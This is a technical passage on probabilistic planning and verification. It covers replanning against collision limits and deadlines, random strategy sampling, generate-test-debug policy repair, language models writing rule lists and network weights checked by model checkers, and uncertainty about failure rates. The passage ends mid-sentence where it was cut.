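Suppose the agent has made nine moves and had two collisions, and each further move has a 0.1 probability of causing a collision, independently of the others. The agent should check whether it can make one more move without a collision.

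| What the planner carries forward | Question it answers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Count and horizon | No collision in one move? | 0.90 |
| Count only | No collision in ten moves? | 0.35 |
| Horizon only | At most two collisions in one move? | 1.00 |
| Neither | At most two collisions in ten moves? | 0.93 |

Resetting the collision count after each action is dangerous because the agent can exceed its limit even if every plan meets it. With a limit of two, the agent could choose a plan that begins with one collision and then avoids all the others, execute the first move, reset the count and choose another plan of the same kind. If it did this ten times, it would hit ten obstacles. Resetting the horizon but keeping the count makes the planner too cautious, because it keeps reserving allowed collisions for moves that are not part of the task.

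Resetting both is reasonable for a different requirement, such as a limit on collisions in any ten consecutive moves by a robot that never stops working. The planner still has to keep a record of recent collisions, since the ten moves can begin before the current one.

For more complicated requirements, a program can rewrite the formula after each step into one that must hold from the next step onwards for the original to hold now. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) describes this operation, called *progression*. For example, "at most two collisions in the next ten moves" becomes "at most one in the next nine" after a collision, and "at most two in the next nine" after a move without one.

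In *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues (2017) keep the original formula and the same end of the horizon throughout the run. At each step, their controller applies the formula to the observed states followed by random future ones, and chooses only the remaining actions. They also divide the permitted chance of a violation by the number of steps. With a limit of 0.1 and ten steps, every new plan would need a satisfaction probability of 0.99, which may be impossible after bad luck.

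A planner can track limits on money and time in the same way. *On Time, Within Budget* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for a system of AI models that must complete a set of dependent subtasks within a fixed budget and deadline. The state consists of the completed subtasks and the remaining budget and time. The planner simulates the rest of the job for each possible allocation of models. It then carries out the allocation with the highest estimated chance of finishing within both limits, observes which subtasks succeeded, and plans again.

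### Replanning against a deadline

The agent in the grid world has unlimited time to plan between moves, but a moving robot has to finish planning before it reaches the obstacle. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) set a deadline of 100 milliseconds for a small wheeled robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. When its laser scanner detects an obstacle, the robot builds a 15-state model of its immediate surroundings and looks for a safe sequence of up to four steps, such as turning left, driving straight, turning left again and continuing. The baseline controller reacted to one obstacle at a time, without checking what its turn would lead to.

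| Test | Collisions, baseline | Collisions, planner | Slowest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end, 45 runs per method | 3 | 0 | 18.76 ms |
| Enclosed area, two 5-minute runs per method | 6 | 0 | 21.62 ms |

The planner met the deadline easily. An earlier system that used a general-purpose model checker in a driving simulation took about three seconds per plan, although the check itself took only about 20 milliseconds. Most of the delay came from compiling the model and passing messages between programs. Chandler and colleagues avoided this delay by building a minimal checker into the robot's own code.

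The evidence on collisions is weaker. All three dead-end runs with a collision were in the baseline group, but this would happen about 12 percent of the time even if the two methods were equally safe. And 45 runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above 6.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The robot's paths are clearer evidence for the planner, which took significantly shorter routes out of the dead end. In the enclosed area, the baseline controller returned to the dead end and spent 89 seconds there in one run and 79 in the other.

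The robot searches the model exhaustively rather than using random runs, following each possible sequence until it finds a safe one or has tried them all. The model contains no probabilities, so the search cannot estimate how likely a plan is to succeed. The model also assumes that obstacles stay still and that the robot's movements are accurate to within a tolerance. These results show that a cheap computer can check a very small model in time, but not that it could run thousands of simulations.

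A simulation-based planner has to fit its runs into the same interval. If one run takes 0.1 milliseconds, a deadline of 100 milliseconds allows 1,000 runs, enough to estimate the probability of a single plan with a margin of about 0.04. Recent planners for larger problems are far slower. *SPARROW* (2026), which plans routes for a robot that may meet blockages, took a median of 2.3 seconds per decision with 5,000 simulations. Replanning at every decision brought the robot to its goal 26 percent faster than replanning only when it met a blockage. With 1,000 simulations, *SPARROW* kept most of this benefit in a fifth of the time.

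Another planner's results also suggest that the last simulations add little. The tree search in *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (2026) took about 42 seconds per decision, at roughly 20 milliseconds per simulated step. Cutting the simulation budget to one sixteenth, which would take under three seconds per decision, caused no statistically clear loss in performance, though the sample size was only ten.

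Using hardware better can save more than reducing the planning budget. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) presents a planner that runs its simulations together as operations on large arrays of numbers. It was at least 20 times as efficient as a leading parallel planner. It also outperformed planners that run one simulation at a time, even though it had only a thousandth of their planning budget.

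An agent can also skip some of the replanning. Lecarpentier and colleagues tested this in a short corridor where, as in the grid world, a failed move takes the agent in the opposite direction. Their agent kept using its old search tree unless a test suggested the tree no longer suited the situation, for example because the agent was far from where most simulations had put it. With such a test, the agent reached the end about as quickly as one that always replanned and needed fewer simulations, but without a test it did worse. For two of the tests, the reduction in simulations disappeared as the failure rate approached one half, because the agent discarded its tree more and more often.

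If the robot keeps moving while it plans, a longer search has another drawback. *Learning Robot Metareasoning* (Magnino, Marino and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that carry out a fixed block of actions while computing the next block. A longer block gives the planner more time, but the robot goes longer without responding to what it observes. In 300 simulated navigation episodes, blocks of five actions gave the highest success rate of any fixed length, while blocks of one action gave the highest total reward. A learned rule that chose the length according to the situation did better than every fixed length on both measures.

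Comparisons of planning speed often report averages, which are not enough to show that a planner meets a safety deadline. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) compares the success of several planners at different average planning times, and warns that a limit on the average does not guarantee that every call finishes in time. A planner that takes 50 milliseconds on 95 percent of its calls and 500 on the rest averages 72.5 milliseconds, but misses a 100-millisecond deadline on one call in twenty. Over ten moves, the chance of at least one late plan is about 40 percent if the delays are independent. The robot therefore needs a safe response to a late plan, such as stopping or continuing with its old plan, and the simulations must include that response for their success rate to describe the real robot.

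## Searching for policies that respond to the state

A replanning agent computes its responses during the task. An agent can instead follow a policy that already contains them, which leaves almost nothing to compute between moves. The search for a policy scores each candidate with its responses included, so it does not undervalue a first move that is good only because the agent can observe the state again afterwards. An engineer can also test the whole policy unchanged on new runs, as with a plan.

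Policies are hard to search because there are so many of them. The ten-move grid world has about a million plans, but a policy for it is a table of 3,000 actions, so there are 4³⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10¹⁸⁰⁶, policies. Backward induction avoids listing them but has to visit every state. A planner that cannot visit every state needs another way to propose policies.

### A policy in 32 bits

Even storing one policy can be impossible. With five moving obstacles, the grid world has up to three trillion states, and a table with one of four actions for each state and step would take 7.5 terabytes. *Lightweight strategy sampling* replaces the table with a single number. (*Strategy* and *scheduler* are other words for a policy.) In the version that D'Argenio and colleagues use for several objectives, the number σ has 32 bits. When a run reaches a state s with k available actions, the simulator takes the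 action in position

(H(σ.s) mod k) + 1

Here σ.s is the bits of σ followed by the bits that describe the state s, and H is a *hash function*, a fixed calculation that turns any string of bits into a number that looks random. The same σ and s always give the same action, so the simulator can store only σ and recompute each decision when needed.

A small hash function shows the idea. Start with h = σ. For each variable v in the state, which occupies b bits, replace h with (h × 2ᵇ + v) mod m, where m is a prime number. With m = 101, four bits per coordinate and the actions in the order up, right, down, left, two neighbouring values of σ give these policies for the cells around the starting corner:

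| Cell | σ = 7 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | left | up |
| (1, 0) | left | up |
| (0, 1) | up | right |
| (1, 1) | up | right |

In *Smart Sampling*, D'Argenio and colleagues use a hash of this form with a much larger prime. The hash value seeds a random number generator that picks the action, which breaks up regular patterns like the ones in the table.

The program hashes the state at every step so that the actions respond to it. Seeding a generator with σ once, at the start of a run, and drawing one number per move would be simpler, but the third draw would be the same whatever state the agent had reached. In a world with the same four actions everywhere, each σ would then stand for a fixed plan. A policy can also depend on the whole history, because the program can update the hash from its previous value and the current state.

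There are only 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, a negligible fraction of the 10¹⁸⁰⁶ policies. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2014), in *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, put the range of a typical hash function and generator at about 10¹⁹ policies, and see no advantage in a larger range until the number of samples approaches it. What matters is the share of policies that are good. If that share is g, then M random policies include at least one good one with probability

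1 − (1 − g)ᴹ

If the share of policies that succeed is g = 0.001, about 3,000 random samples give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if a policy succeeds only by choosing the one right action out of four in each of twenty states, the share is 4⁻²⁰, or one in 1.1 trillion. Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2024) say in *Digging for Decision Trees* that sampling usually fails in this situation.

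Giving the hash less information raises the share of good policies. In an open-pit mine, for example, a policy sends each truck to a shovel or a dump. The hash's only inputs are whether a truck is waiting for instructions and, for each site, the number of trucks queuing there or on their way, up to a cap.

The grid world shows how much this can help. Suppose the hash receives four bits, each showing whether one of the neighbouring cells holds an obstacle. There are 16 possible patterns and 4¹⁶ = 2³² policies. If the cells to the left and right are both clear, a horizontal move cannot cause a collision, whether it works or reverses. The same is true of vertical moves. In six of the 16 patterns, exactly one of the two directions is clear, and a random policy picks it half the time. One policy in 2⁶ = 64 therefore picks the clear direction in all six patterns and can collide only in cells with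 obstacles in both directions. A sample of 300 policies has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of these. If the hash received the full state, the policy would have to make a separate choice in every such state, and the chance of getting just twenty of them right would be about one in a million.

These policies cannot respond to anything the hash leaves out, such as the number of collisions so far. But the hash can also include too much detail. If it included the exact clock time, which never repeats, every policy would behave as if it chose actions at random.

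The number σ is also useless as an explanation. To give mine operators a readable one, Budde and colleagues record the decisions that the chosen policy makes in its test runs, remove the duplicates, and use the program dtControl to condense the list into a decision tree. The list covers only the states that those runs visited.

### Smart sampling

Giving every sampled policy the same number of runs wastes most of them on bad policies. Smart sampling, whose halving rounds appeared earlier as a way to choose among finished plans, begins with two steps that decide how many policies to try. With a budget of 100,000 runs per round, it works like this:

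1. Draw 317 policies (the square root of the budget, rounded up) and run each 317 times. Note the highest success rate, p̂.
2. Draw a new set of about 100,000 × p̂ policies and run each 1/p̂ times, rounded up. Keep every policy that succeeds at least once.
3. Divide another 100,000 runs among the remaining policies, and drop the worse half. Repeat until one policy is left or the estimates are precise enough.

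If p̂ is 0.2, the second step tries 20,000 policies with five runs each, and a policy that succeeds 20 percent of the time has a 67 percent chance of surviving. The rule suits requirements that even good policies seldom meet. In the grid world, where p̂ might be 0.9, the second step would try 90,000 policies with two runs each, and a policy that succeeds only half the time would have a 75 percent chance of surviving. The halving rounds would then do almost all the selection.

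D'Argenio and colleagues put the saving at more than a factor of

N / (2 + log₂ N)

where N is the number of runs needed to estimate one policy. The figure fits a comparison in which there are also N policies. Equal treatment takes N × N runs, while smart sampling takes N runs for each of the two opening steps and each of the log₂ N halvings. For a margin of 0.01 at 99 percent confidence, Okamoto's bound gives N = 26,492, so the saving would be nearly 1,600-fold. The measured saving was smaller. On a model of a wireless network protocol, smart sampling took 1.2 million runs per result, and an earlier experiment with equal treatment took 272 million, about 226 times as many. The two experiments did not match the formula's assumptions, since the earlier one sampled only 4,000 policies and the new one used 100,000 runs per round.

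The method scales well with the number of states. In a model with about 5 × 10¹⁶ states, six tourists try to agree on a meeting place, and the goal is to find a policy that minimizes the probability that they meet in time. For two deadlines, the true minimum probabilities were 0.5 and 0.75. Smart sampling estimated them as 0.496 and 0.745, each in a few tens of seconds on 64 processor cores.

The method does less well when few policies are close to optimal. On a self-stabilising protocol, in which a network has to recover from a faulty state, the estimates missed the true optimum by more than the margin of 0.01. Tests against a threshold also take longer as the threshold approaches the optimum. For a wired network protocol with an optimum of 0.86, testing a threshold of 0.8 took 3.5 seconds, while testing 0.85 took 737 seconds.

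Halving can also discard a good policy. Even a policy that succeeds in 95 percent of runs may fail in an early round, where a single failure may be enough to eliminate it. Others will survive if the sample contains many good policies, but if this was the only one, none remain. D'Argenio and colleagues suggest dropping fewer policies in the early rounds when good ones are rare.

### Several objectives

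An engineer may want the agent both to stay within its collision limit and to reach the far corner, but the policy that does best on one might not do best on the other. The *Pareto front* is the set of achievable combinations of results where no policy can improve one result without worsening another. The multi-objective method of D'Argenio and colleagues extends strategy sampling to estimate this front.

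Each run of a policy counts towards all the objectives, so each policy gets a confidence interval for every objective. Suppose policy A's intervals have lower ends of 0.95 for the collision limit and 0.2 for the corner, and policy B's have lower ends of 0.8 and 0.7. An agent that tosses a fair coin before starting to choose between A and B achieves at least the averages, 0.875 and 0.45. Biased coins give the other points on the line between A and B. The program draws the outline of all such combinations and reports it as achievable. The whole outline is correct with the stated confidence as long as the error allowance covers all the intervals together.

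The table compares the results with those of exact model checkers on five of the 40 benchmark problems. The last column gives the factor by which the estimated front must be stretched to cover the true one, so 1 is perfect. The ranges span all the variants and settings in the experiment.

| Benchmark | Objectives | States | Exact method | Sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree | 6 | 317 | over 1 hour | 10 s to 8.4 min | 1.00 to 1.42 |
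| Deep-sea treasure | 2 | 532,000 | 3.8 min | 2.4 to 22 s | 1.35 to 1.71 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 2 | 10.7 million | 15 min | 5.6 to 13 s | 7.3 to 18.7 |
| Mars rover | 2 | 1.38 million | 1.3 min | 1.5 to 9.7 s | 15 to 44 |
| Breakable bottles | 3 | 40.6 million | over 1 hour | 9.8 to 28 s | 44 to 117 |

Sampling was usually faster on the large problems, but the quality of its results varied. In the fruit-tree problems, most policies are close to the front, so a random sample does well. In other problems, the estimated front was far from the true one at its worst point. The results also depended on chance, and three repetitions on a racetrack problem gave clearly different fronts.

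The most successful variant, which replaced each policy it dropped with a new random one, won on 28 of the 37 problems that had a unique winner. Trying 3,333 policies with 30 runs each usually beat trying 100 policies with 1,000 runs each, so testing more policies usually helped more than estimating each one more precisely.

### Why there is no upper limit

A sound lower bound on one policy's satisfaction probability is also a lower bound for the best policy. But sampling cannot rule out a better policy, just as it cannot rule out a better plan. Suppose the best of a million sampled policies succeeds 80 percent of the time, while one policy in a billion always succeeds. The sample has a 99.9 percent chance of missing every policy that always succeeds, and its results would then look the same as if none existed.

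D'Argenio and colleagues also describe a version that never stops sampling. If every policy has some chance of being drawn, the program will eventually draw the best ones, and its optimistic estimate will then be a valid upper limit. But the program cannot detect when this has happened, so the estimate cannot be used as a limit at any particular time.

A random search that finds no good policy still limits how common good policies can be. If none of 10,000 random policies is good, and the runs would have identified a good one, then the share of good policies is below 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence. But 0.03 percent of 10¹⁸⁰⁶ policies is 3 × 10¹⁸⁰², so there could still be an enormous number of good policies.

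### Generate, test and debug

Random sampling treats each policy as a separate lottery ticket. An older approach starts with a sensible policy and repairs it. Younes, Musliner and Simmons (2003), in *A framework for planning in continuous-time stochastic domains*, proposed using the runs that expose a policy's failure to find out what went wrong. Younes and Simmons (2004), in *Policy Generation for Continuous-time Stochastic Domains with Concurrency*, turned the proposal into a planner called Tempastic:

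1. *Generate* an initial policy.
2. *Test* it on simulated runs with a sequential test. If it passes, return it.
3. *Debug* it by finding the worst fault in the failed runs and repairing the policy.
4. Test the repaired policy. If it fails as well, keep the better of the two and return to step 3.

In one example, a traveller has to take a package from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to the company Honeywell in Minneapolis. The traveller must have a probability of at least 0.9 of arriving within 300 time units without losing the package. Taxis, planes and other passengers follow their own random timing.

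Tempastic gets an initial policy by leaving out chance. It uses an ordinary planner that treats every event as a choice, including the plane's departure, and can pick any possible duration. The resulting plan takes a taxi to the airport, checks in at time 23, lands in Minneapolis at 150 and reaches Honeywell at 173. Tempastic then steps through the plan and records the action for each state, using "wait" when the traveller does not control the next event. From these eleven examples it learns a decision tree, which gives an action for every state, including those the plan never visits.

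This policy fails the test, partly because the plane may fill up before the traveller checks in. The time until it fills has an exponential distribution with an average of 100 units, so even if check-in ends at 24, as in the plan, there is a 21 percent chance (1 − e^(−0.24)) that the plane is already full. If it is full, the traveller waits at the airport, where the package may disappear.

### Finding the fault

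The last event before a failure is often not its cause. Younes and Simmons therefore score events by how much they reduce the prospect of success. The program collects the states in the recorded runs and calculates how often each state followed each other state. It gives a value of +1 to success and −1 to failure, which includes running out of time. Every other state s gets the value

V(s) = γ Σₛ′ p(s′; s) V(s′)

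where p(s′; s) is the observed frequency of moving from s to s′, and γ is a number below 1 that weakens the influence of distant outcomes. An event that takes a run from s to s′ scores V(s′) − V(s). The program adds up each event's scores over all its occurrences, and the event with the lowest total is the main suspect.

Suppose there are ten runs with γ = 0.9. In six, the traveller checks in and then succeeds. In the other four, the plane fills up and the package later disappears. Being on the plane has a value of 0.9, and being stranded has a value of −0.9. The value of being at the airport before either event is

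0.9 × (0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.162

Each time the plane fills up, the value falls by 1.062, for a total of −4.25. Each loss of the package lowers it by only 0.1, from −0.9 to −1, for a total of −0.4. The full plane correctly receives most of the blame under these scores, although every failed run ended with a lost package.

The real runs gave a similar picture. The numbers are averages over five repetitions.

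| Policy | Event | Total score | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Plane fills up | −24.1 | 41.8 |
| Initial | Package lost in Minneapolis | −14.7 | 15.0 |
| Initial | Package lost in Pittsburgh | −6.8 | 36.4 |
| After first repair | Package lost in Minneapolis | −94.3 | 101.6 |
| After first repair | Plane arrives in Minneapolis | −19.9 | 99.4 |

In the initial policy's runs, the package disappeared more often in Pittsburgh than in Minneapolis, but the Pittsburgh losses ranked lower because they happened only after the plane had filled up. The totals grow with the number of runs, so we can use them to rank the faults of one policy but not to tell whether the second policy is worse than the first.

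In the last row, the plane's arrival has a negative score because trouble tends to follow it, even though the traveller cannot succeed unless the plane arrives. The scores measure only which events accompany failure, so the repair step has to determine whether avoiding an event would help.

### Repairing the policy

For the chosen fault, the program merges the failed runs into one typical *failure scenario* by keeping the events that occur in all of them and averaging their times. In one such scenario, the traveller enters a taxi at 0.9 and sets off at 1.8, the plane fills up at 13.3, the taxi arrives at 30.1 and the package disappears at 44.0.

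The ordinary planner then has to find a plan that succeeds even though the plane fills up on schedule. It starts from the state just before the fault and moves back to earlier states if it finds no plan. In this case, it goes back to just after the traveller enters the taxi. The new plan has the traveller get out, reserve a seat, get back in and continue as before. The program adds the new state-action examples to the decision tree, where they override any conflicting old ones.

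The reservation also stops the losses in Pittsburgh, because the traveller no longer gets stranded there. The main remaining fault is in Minneapolis, where the taxi may be away when the plane lands and the package may vanish during the wait. The second repair puts the package in a safety box until the taxi returns, and the resulting policy passes the test.

Younes and Simmons timed each stage on a 650 MHz Pentium III computer. They also tried a variant in which the traveller can reserve a taxi but has no safety box, with the threshold lowered to 0.85. Both error probabilities of the test were 0.01.

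| Stage | Safety box | Taxi reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Test of initial policy | 0.08 s | 0.14 s |
| First analysis and repair | 0.65 s | 0.68 s |
| Test of second policy | 0.47 s | 5.49 s |
| Second analysis and repair | 0.03 s | 2.57 s |
| Test of third policy | 0.34 s | 1.32 s |
| Total | 1.58 s | 10.19 s |

The second repair was slower in the taxi variant because the planner had to go much further back, to a point where a reservation would still help. Finding the fault never took more than 0.13 seconds, even in stricter tests, because this step reuses the runs from the failed test.

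Two repairs are enough here because the faults are few and each has a simple remedy. The search only moves from one policy to a better one, so it can get stuck, and Younes and Simmons do not claim that it always finds an acceptable policy. Each repair also leads to another test, so the error allowance has to cover all the tests. With three tests at 0.01 each, the chance of accepting a bad policy is at most 3 percent.

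The 2003 framework can test a policy for any system of discrete events that a program can simulate. The repair step needs more than a simulator, because the ordinary planner requires a description of which events exist, when they can happen and what they change.

### Rule lists written by language models

A language model can both generate and repair policies. In their October 2026 study, Arya and colleagues used one this way to produce policies that work on many maps, including maps larger than any the model saw. Their agent has to visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Under the policy, it must reach each goal with a probability of at least 0.8 and avoid the obstacle on each leg with a probability of at least 0.7. Further requirements forbid visiting the goals out of order.

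The model writes a *rule list*, an ordered list of conditions and actions, in which the first rule that permits a move determines the action. The conditions use features such as *closer* (the move shortens the path to the next goal) and *risky* (the move could slip into the obstacle's path or into a later goal). One rule permits any move that is closer, is not risky, and does not hit a wall or the obstacle or enter a goal too early. The only numbers allowed in rules are 0 and 1, so the model cannot write instructions for a particular cell of a particular map.

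PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the probability of meeting each requirement on a few training maps. If a requirement fails, the feedback includes the two states from which runs most often enter a situation that no policy could recover from. For each state, it gives the rule that decided the move, along with the features and immediate risk of every possible move. The feedback omits the best move so that the model has to fix the rule instead of copying an answer.

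In one example, the agent had only a 0.187 probability of avoiding the obstacle on the first leg. According to PRISM, 19 percent of runs failed from a single state, where a rule allowed only "down", a move with a 15 percent chance of slipping into the obstacle. The language model added "not risky" to that rule, which removed such moves wherever the rule applied, on every map.

The search makes several separate attempts, each with up to seven rounds of feedback. A program then tries small edits to the best lists, such as swapping two rules. The table shows the average percentage of new test maps on which the final policies met every requirement.

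| Source of the policy | Random maps | Maps with a common layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1 | 94.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84.9 | 68.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0 | 60.2 |
| Decision tree, same features | 57.7 | 59.7 |
| Decision tree, raw positions | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The figure of about 90 percent, against at most 77 percent for the baselines, is for Claude Haiku 5.5. Comparing the two decision trees shows how much the results depend on the handwritten features, which raised coverage on random maps from 1 to 58 percent. No method succeeded on the long Pac-Man games in the test, where the limit on the probability of being caught was just above the lowest achievable value.

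Feedback helped more than extra attempts did. On random maps, the model's first list met the requirements 76 percent of the time. Starting afresh many times raised this only to 77 percent. Using about the same number of model calls for feedback raised it to 91 percent.

Checking an existing rule list on a new map takes a median of 2.7 seconds, while computing a separate policy for that map with PRISM takes 15 to 103 times as long. But writing the list first takes a median of 808 seconds, longer than computing a policy for any map size in the timing tests. A list therefore saves time only after it has been used on about nine maps of 10 × 10 cells or three of 14 × 14.

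PRISM's check uses no random runs and is exact up to small numerical bounds. It needs the probability of every outcome in every state that the policy can reach. Fixing the policy shrinks the model, because PRISM can ignore the actions the policy never takes. For Pac-Man games of length 100, Arya and colleagues could not build the complete model, but they could check their rule lists on a reduced one with 14.1 million states.

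### Writing the weights of a neural network

A language model can also write a policy as a neural network, number by number and without any training. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, tried this with two models. It is possible because small networks can express rules exactly. If f and c are whole numbers and relu(z) is the larger of z and 0, then

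relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

is 1 when f is at least c, and 0 otherwise. Two artificial neurons can therefore test a condition such as "fuel is at least 4", and further neurons can combine several conditions into a rule.

In 18 attempts on three small problems, the language model's first network always had the highest possible satisfaction probability, according to an exact check with Storm. A harder requirement, that a taxi complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel, showed why the check is necessary. In one attempt, the first network always succeeded, although it chose an optimal action in only 38 percent of states. Gross then had the language model correct the network's choices from a list of optimal actions. The corrected network chose an optimal action in 98.4 percent of states, but its satisfaction probability fell from 1 to 0. One round of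 feedback from Storm brought the probability back to 1.

Both numbers make sense, because a wrong action matters only if the taxi reaches the state where the policy would take it, and a single wrong action in a state that every run passes through can make every run fail. A policy's agreement with the best actions is therefore a poor substitute for its satisfaction probability. The evidence covers only small problems, with at most 16,496 states and networks of two layers with 32 neurons each.

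### What a failed check changes

The methods differ most in how they handle a failure. On the earlier map, for example, the agent is still at (1, 0) after its second move fails, and its next few moves lead it into obstacles.

| Method | Information from the failure | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy sampling | A lower success rate | None; the search may drop the policy |
| Generate, test and debug | The event that did the damage, and a typical sequence around it | New actions for the states in the repair plan, and for similar states in the tree |
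| Rule list with feedback | The state, the rule that decided and the risk of each move | A revised rule, which applies on every map |

Strategy sampling cannot correct only the decision at (1, 0), because changing one bit of σ would also change the actions in many other states. A policy's neighbours are therefore no more promising than any random policy. However, the method needs only a simulator and can try thousands of policies in seconds. The debugging planner would look for a way out from (1, 0) and might add "down" there. A language model could write a rule against moving in a direction with an obstacle on either side, which would cover (1, 0) and cells on new maps. A rule that broad can also do harm elsewhere, so the list needs a complete check after every revision.

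An exact check can give the planner feedback about a dangerous state however seldom the agent reaches it, while a simulation shows only what happens in its runs. If a fault causes one failure in a thousand runs on average, 37 percent of tests with 1,000 runs will miss it. Arya and colleagues suggest statistical model checking for maps too large for PRISM. The planner would then have to get its feedback from failed runs, as in Younes and Simmons's work, and would need new runs to test each repair.

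## Unknown failure rates and inaccurate simulators

Every test so far measures how a plan performs in the simulator. If the simulator is inaccurate, more runs make that measurement more precise but don't correct the simulator's error. For example, suppose the agent follows the plan of ten "down" moves with an obstacle directly above its starting corner. A successful move leaves the agent against the edge, and a failed move sends it into the obstacle, so the plan meets the requirement exactly when at most two moves fail. Replacing the collision rate q with the failure rate p in the earlier formula for independent collisions gives the probability f(p) that the plan meets the requirement.

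Suppose the simulator uses a failure rate of 0.1, but the real rate is 0.2. A million runs would put the satisfaction probability at 0.930, with a margin of error of 0.0005, but the real agent would succeed 68 percent of the time.

An engineer who knows how wrong the simulator can be can bound the error in a plan's satisfaction probability. If the simulated failure rate of each move is within ε of the real one, each move adds at most ε to the chance that the simulated and real runs diverge. Over ten moves, the satisfaction probability is therefore off by at most 10ε. With ε = 0.01, a plan certified at 0.926 in the simulator is guaranteed a real probability of at least 0.826. The actual loss is often smaller. For example, raising p from 0.1 to 0.11 lowers f from 0.930 to 0.912.

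### Chance and ignorance

Even someone who knows p exactly cannot predict whether the next move will fail. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, and no amount of data removes it. Uncertainty about p itself is *epistemic*, and it shrinks as the agent observes more of its own moves.

In an example from Belzner and Gabor, an agent has observed ten of its moves, two of which failed. With a uniform prior, its belief about p is Beta(3, 9), which has mean 0.25 and puts p between 0.06 and 0.52 with probability 0.95. Over that range, the satisfaction probability of the "down" plan falls from 0.98 to 0.04. The agent can narrow the range by observing more real moves, but not by running more simulations. After 20 failures in 100 moves, the range for p would be about 0.13 to 0.29, and the satisfaction probability would fall from 0.87 to 0.41 over it.

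A function such as f, which gives the satisfaction probability for each value of an unknown parameter, is called a *satisfaction function*. *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* (Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti, 2014) defined it for models in which events happen at random times, and proved that it is smooth under mild conditions. Runs at one parameter value therefore also help estimate the probability at nearby values. The paper's method spreads a few runs over many values and fits a curve with an error band to the yes-or-no results. It was several orders of magnitude faster than estimating the probability at each value separately.

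### Averaging over the failure rate

Belzner and Gabor reduce the curve to a single number by weighting each failure rate by its plausibility. If b(p) is the density of the belief about p, the *subjective satisfaction* is

∫ f(p) b(p) dp

Their algorithm estimates this average without computing f:

1. Draw a failure rate from Beta(3, 9).
2. Simulate the whole plan once at that rate, and test the run.
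3. Add the result to a separate Beta distribution, which describes the belief about the average satisfaction probability.
4. Apply the Bayesian stopping rule described earlier, or return to step 1.

For the "down" plan the average has an exact value, which differs from the results of two simpler methods:

| Failure rate in the simulation | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|
| The observed rate, 0.2, in every run | 0.678 |
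| The mean of the belief, 0.25, in every run | 0.526 |
| A new draw from Beta(3, 9) for each run | 0.550 |

The simulator has to keep the same failure rate throughout a run because the real agent has only one. If it drew a new rate before every move, each move would fail independently with probability 0.25, and the result would again be 0.526.

The observed rate is especially misleading when the agent has been lucky. After one failure in ten moves, a simulator that uses a failure rate of 0.1 gives the plan a satisfaction probability of 0.930, above a threshold of 0.9. Averaging over the agent's belief about the failure rate gives only 0.744. After no failures, the observed rate is zero, so any plan that works when no move fails passes the check.

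Belzner and Gabor compared both methods in the grid-world experiment described earlier, using a threshold of 0.9 and a required confidence of 0.95. The program recorded ten moves in each world before evaluating a plan. To find the errors, they estimated each plan's satisfaction probability from 10,000 runs at the true rate. Averaging over the belief kept both kinds of error within the 5 percent limit, but using the observed rate led to too many false acceptances. The published graphs show one example with ten observations, and they report the same pattern for other numbers of observations.

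The experiment favours averaging because the uniform prior matches the distribution of the true rates. It also mixes easy and hard cases. Because the rates are spread from 0 to 1, many random plans are far above or far below the threshold and therefore easy to judge correctly.

### A good average can hide a bad rate

Suppose the agent has seen ten moves and none failed. Its belief about the failure rate p is then Beta(1, 11), and the average satisfaction probability of the "down" plan is 0.91, so a check of the average against the 0.9 threshold would accept the plan. But f(p) reaches 0.9 only if p is at most about 0.116, which has a 74 percent chance under this belief. The accepted plan therefore has about a one in four chance of falling short of the threshold at the agent's real failure rate.

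An engineer can ask for more than a good average:

| Requirement | Condition | Result after ten clean moves |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The average of f(p) is at least 0.9 | 0.91: pass |
| High confidence | f(p) is at least 0.9 with probability at least 0.95 | 0.74: fail |
| Worst case | f(p) is at least 0.9 for every p from 0 to 0.24 | 0.56 at p = 0.24: fail |

The range in the last row contains 95 percent of the belief. More failures always make this plan worse, so checking it at the highest failure rate in that range gives the same result as the high-confidence requirement. The plan would pass both checks after 24 moves without a failure. If the worst-case check included every rate up to 1, no number of observations would be enough for the plan to pass.

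The average is appropriate when the same decision applies to many agents with different failure rates and only the total number of violations matters. However, a single robot with a fixed but unknown fault will have the same high failure rate on every mission. The high-confidence requirement limits the chance of sending out such a robot.

The choice of requirement can also change which policy is best. In an example from *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026), one policy is better for some values of two unknown parameters, and another is better for the rest. Near the boundary between these two sets of values, an approximate calculation cannot determine which policy is better.

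Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, describe a drone that can take a short route past obstacles or a longer one through open space. The short route is safe in light wind but not in strong wind. Planning for the worst weather may be too cautious, so they limit the *violation risk*, the probability that new conditions bring the drone's success probability below a given threshold. They learn a policy in one set of sampled conditions and test it in another. With 300 test conditions, they guaranteed a success probability of 0.71 with a violation risk of at most 2.7 percent, at 99 percent confidence. The measured risk was 0.3 percent. Ignoring the five worst test conditions allows a higher guaranteed success probability but raises the limit on the violation risk to 5.2 percent.

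### One rate in many places

Worst-case calculations often let an imaginary opponent choose the failure rate from a range. The result depends on whether the opponent has to choose one rate for the whole run. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two places. At one it is safe only if its next move works, and at the other only if the move fails. For any shared rate p, the satisfaction probability is

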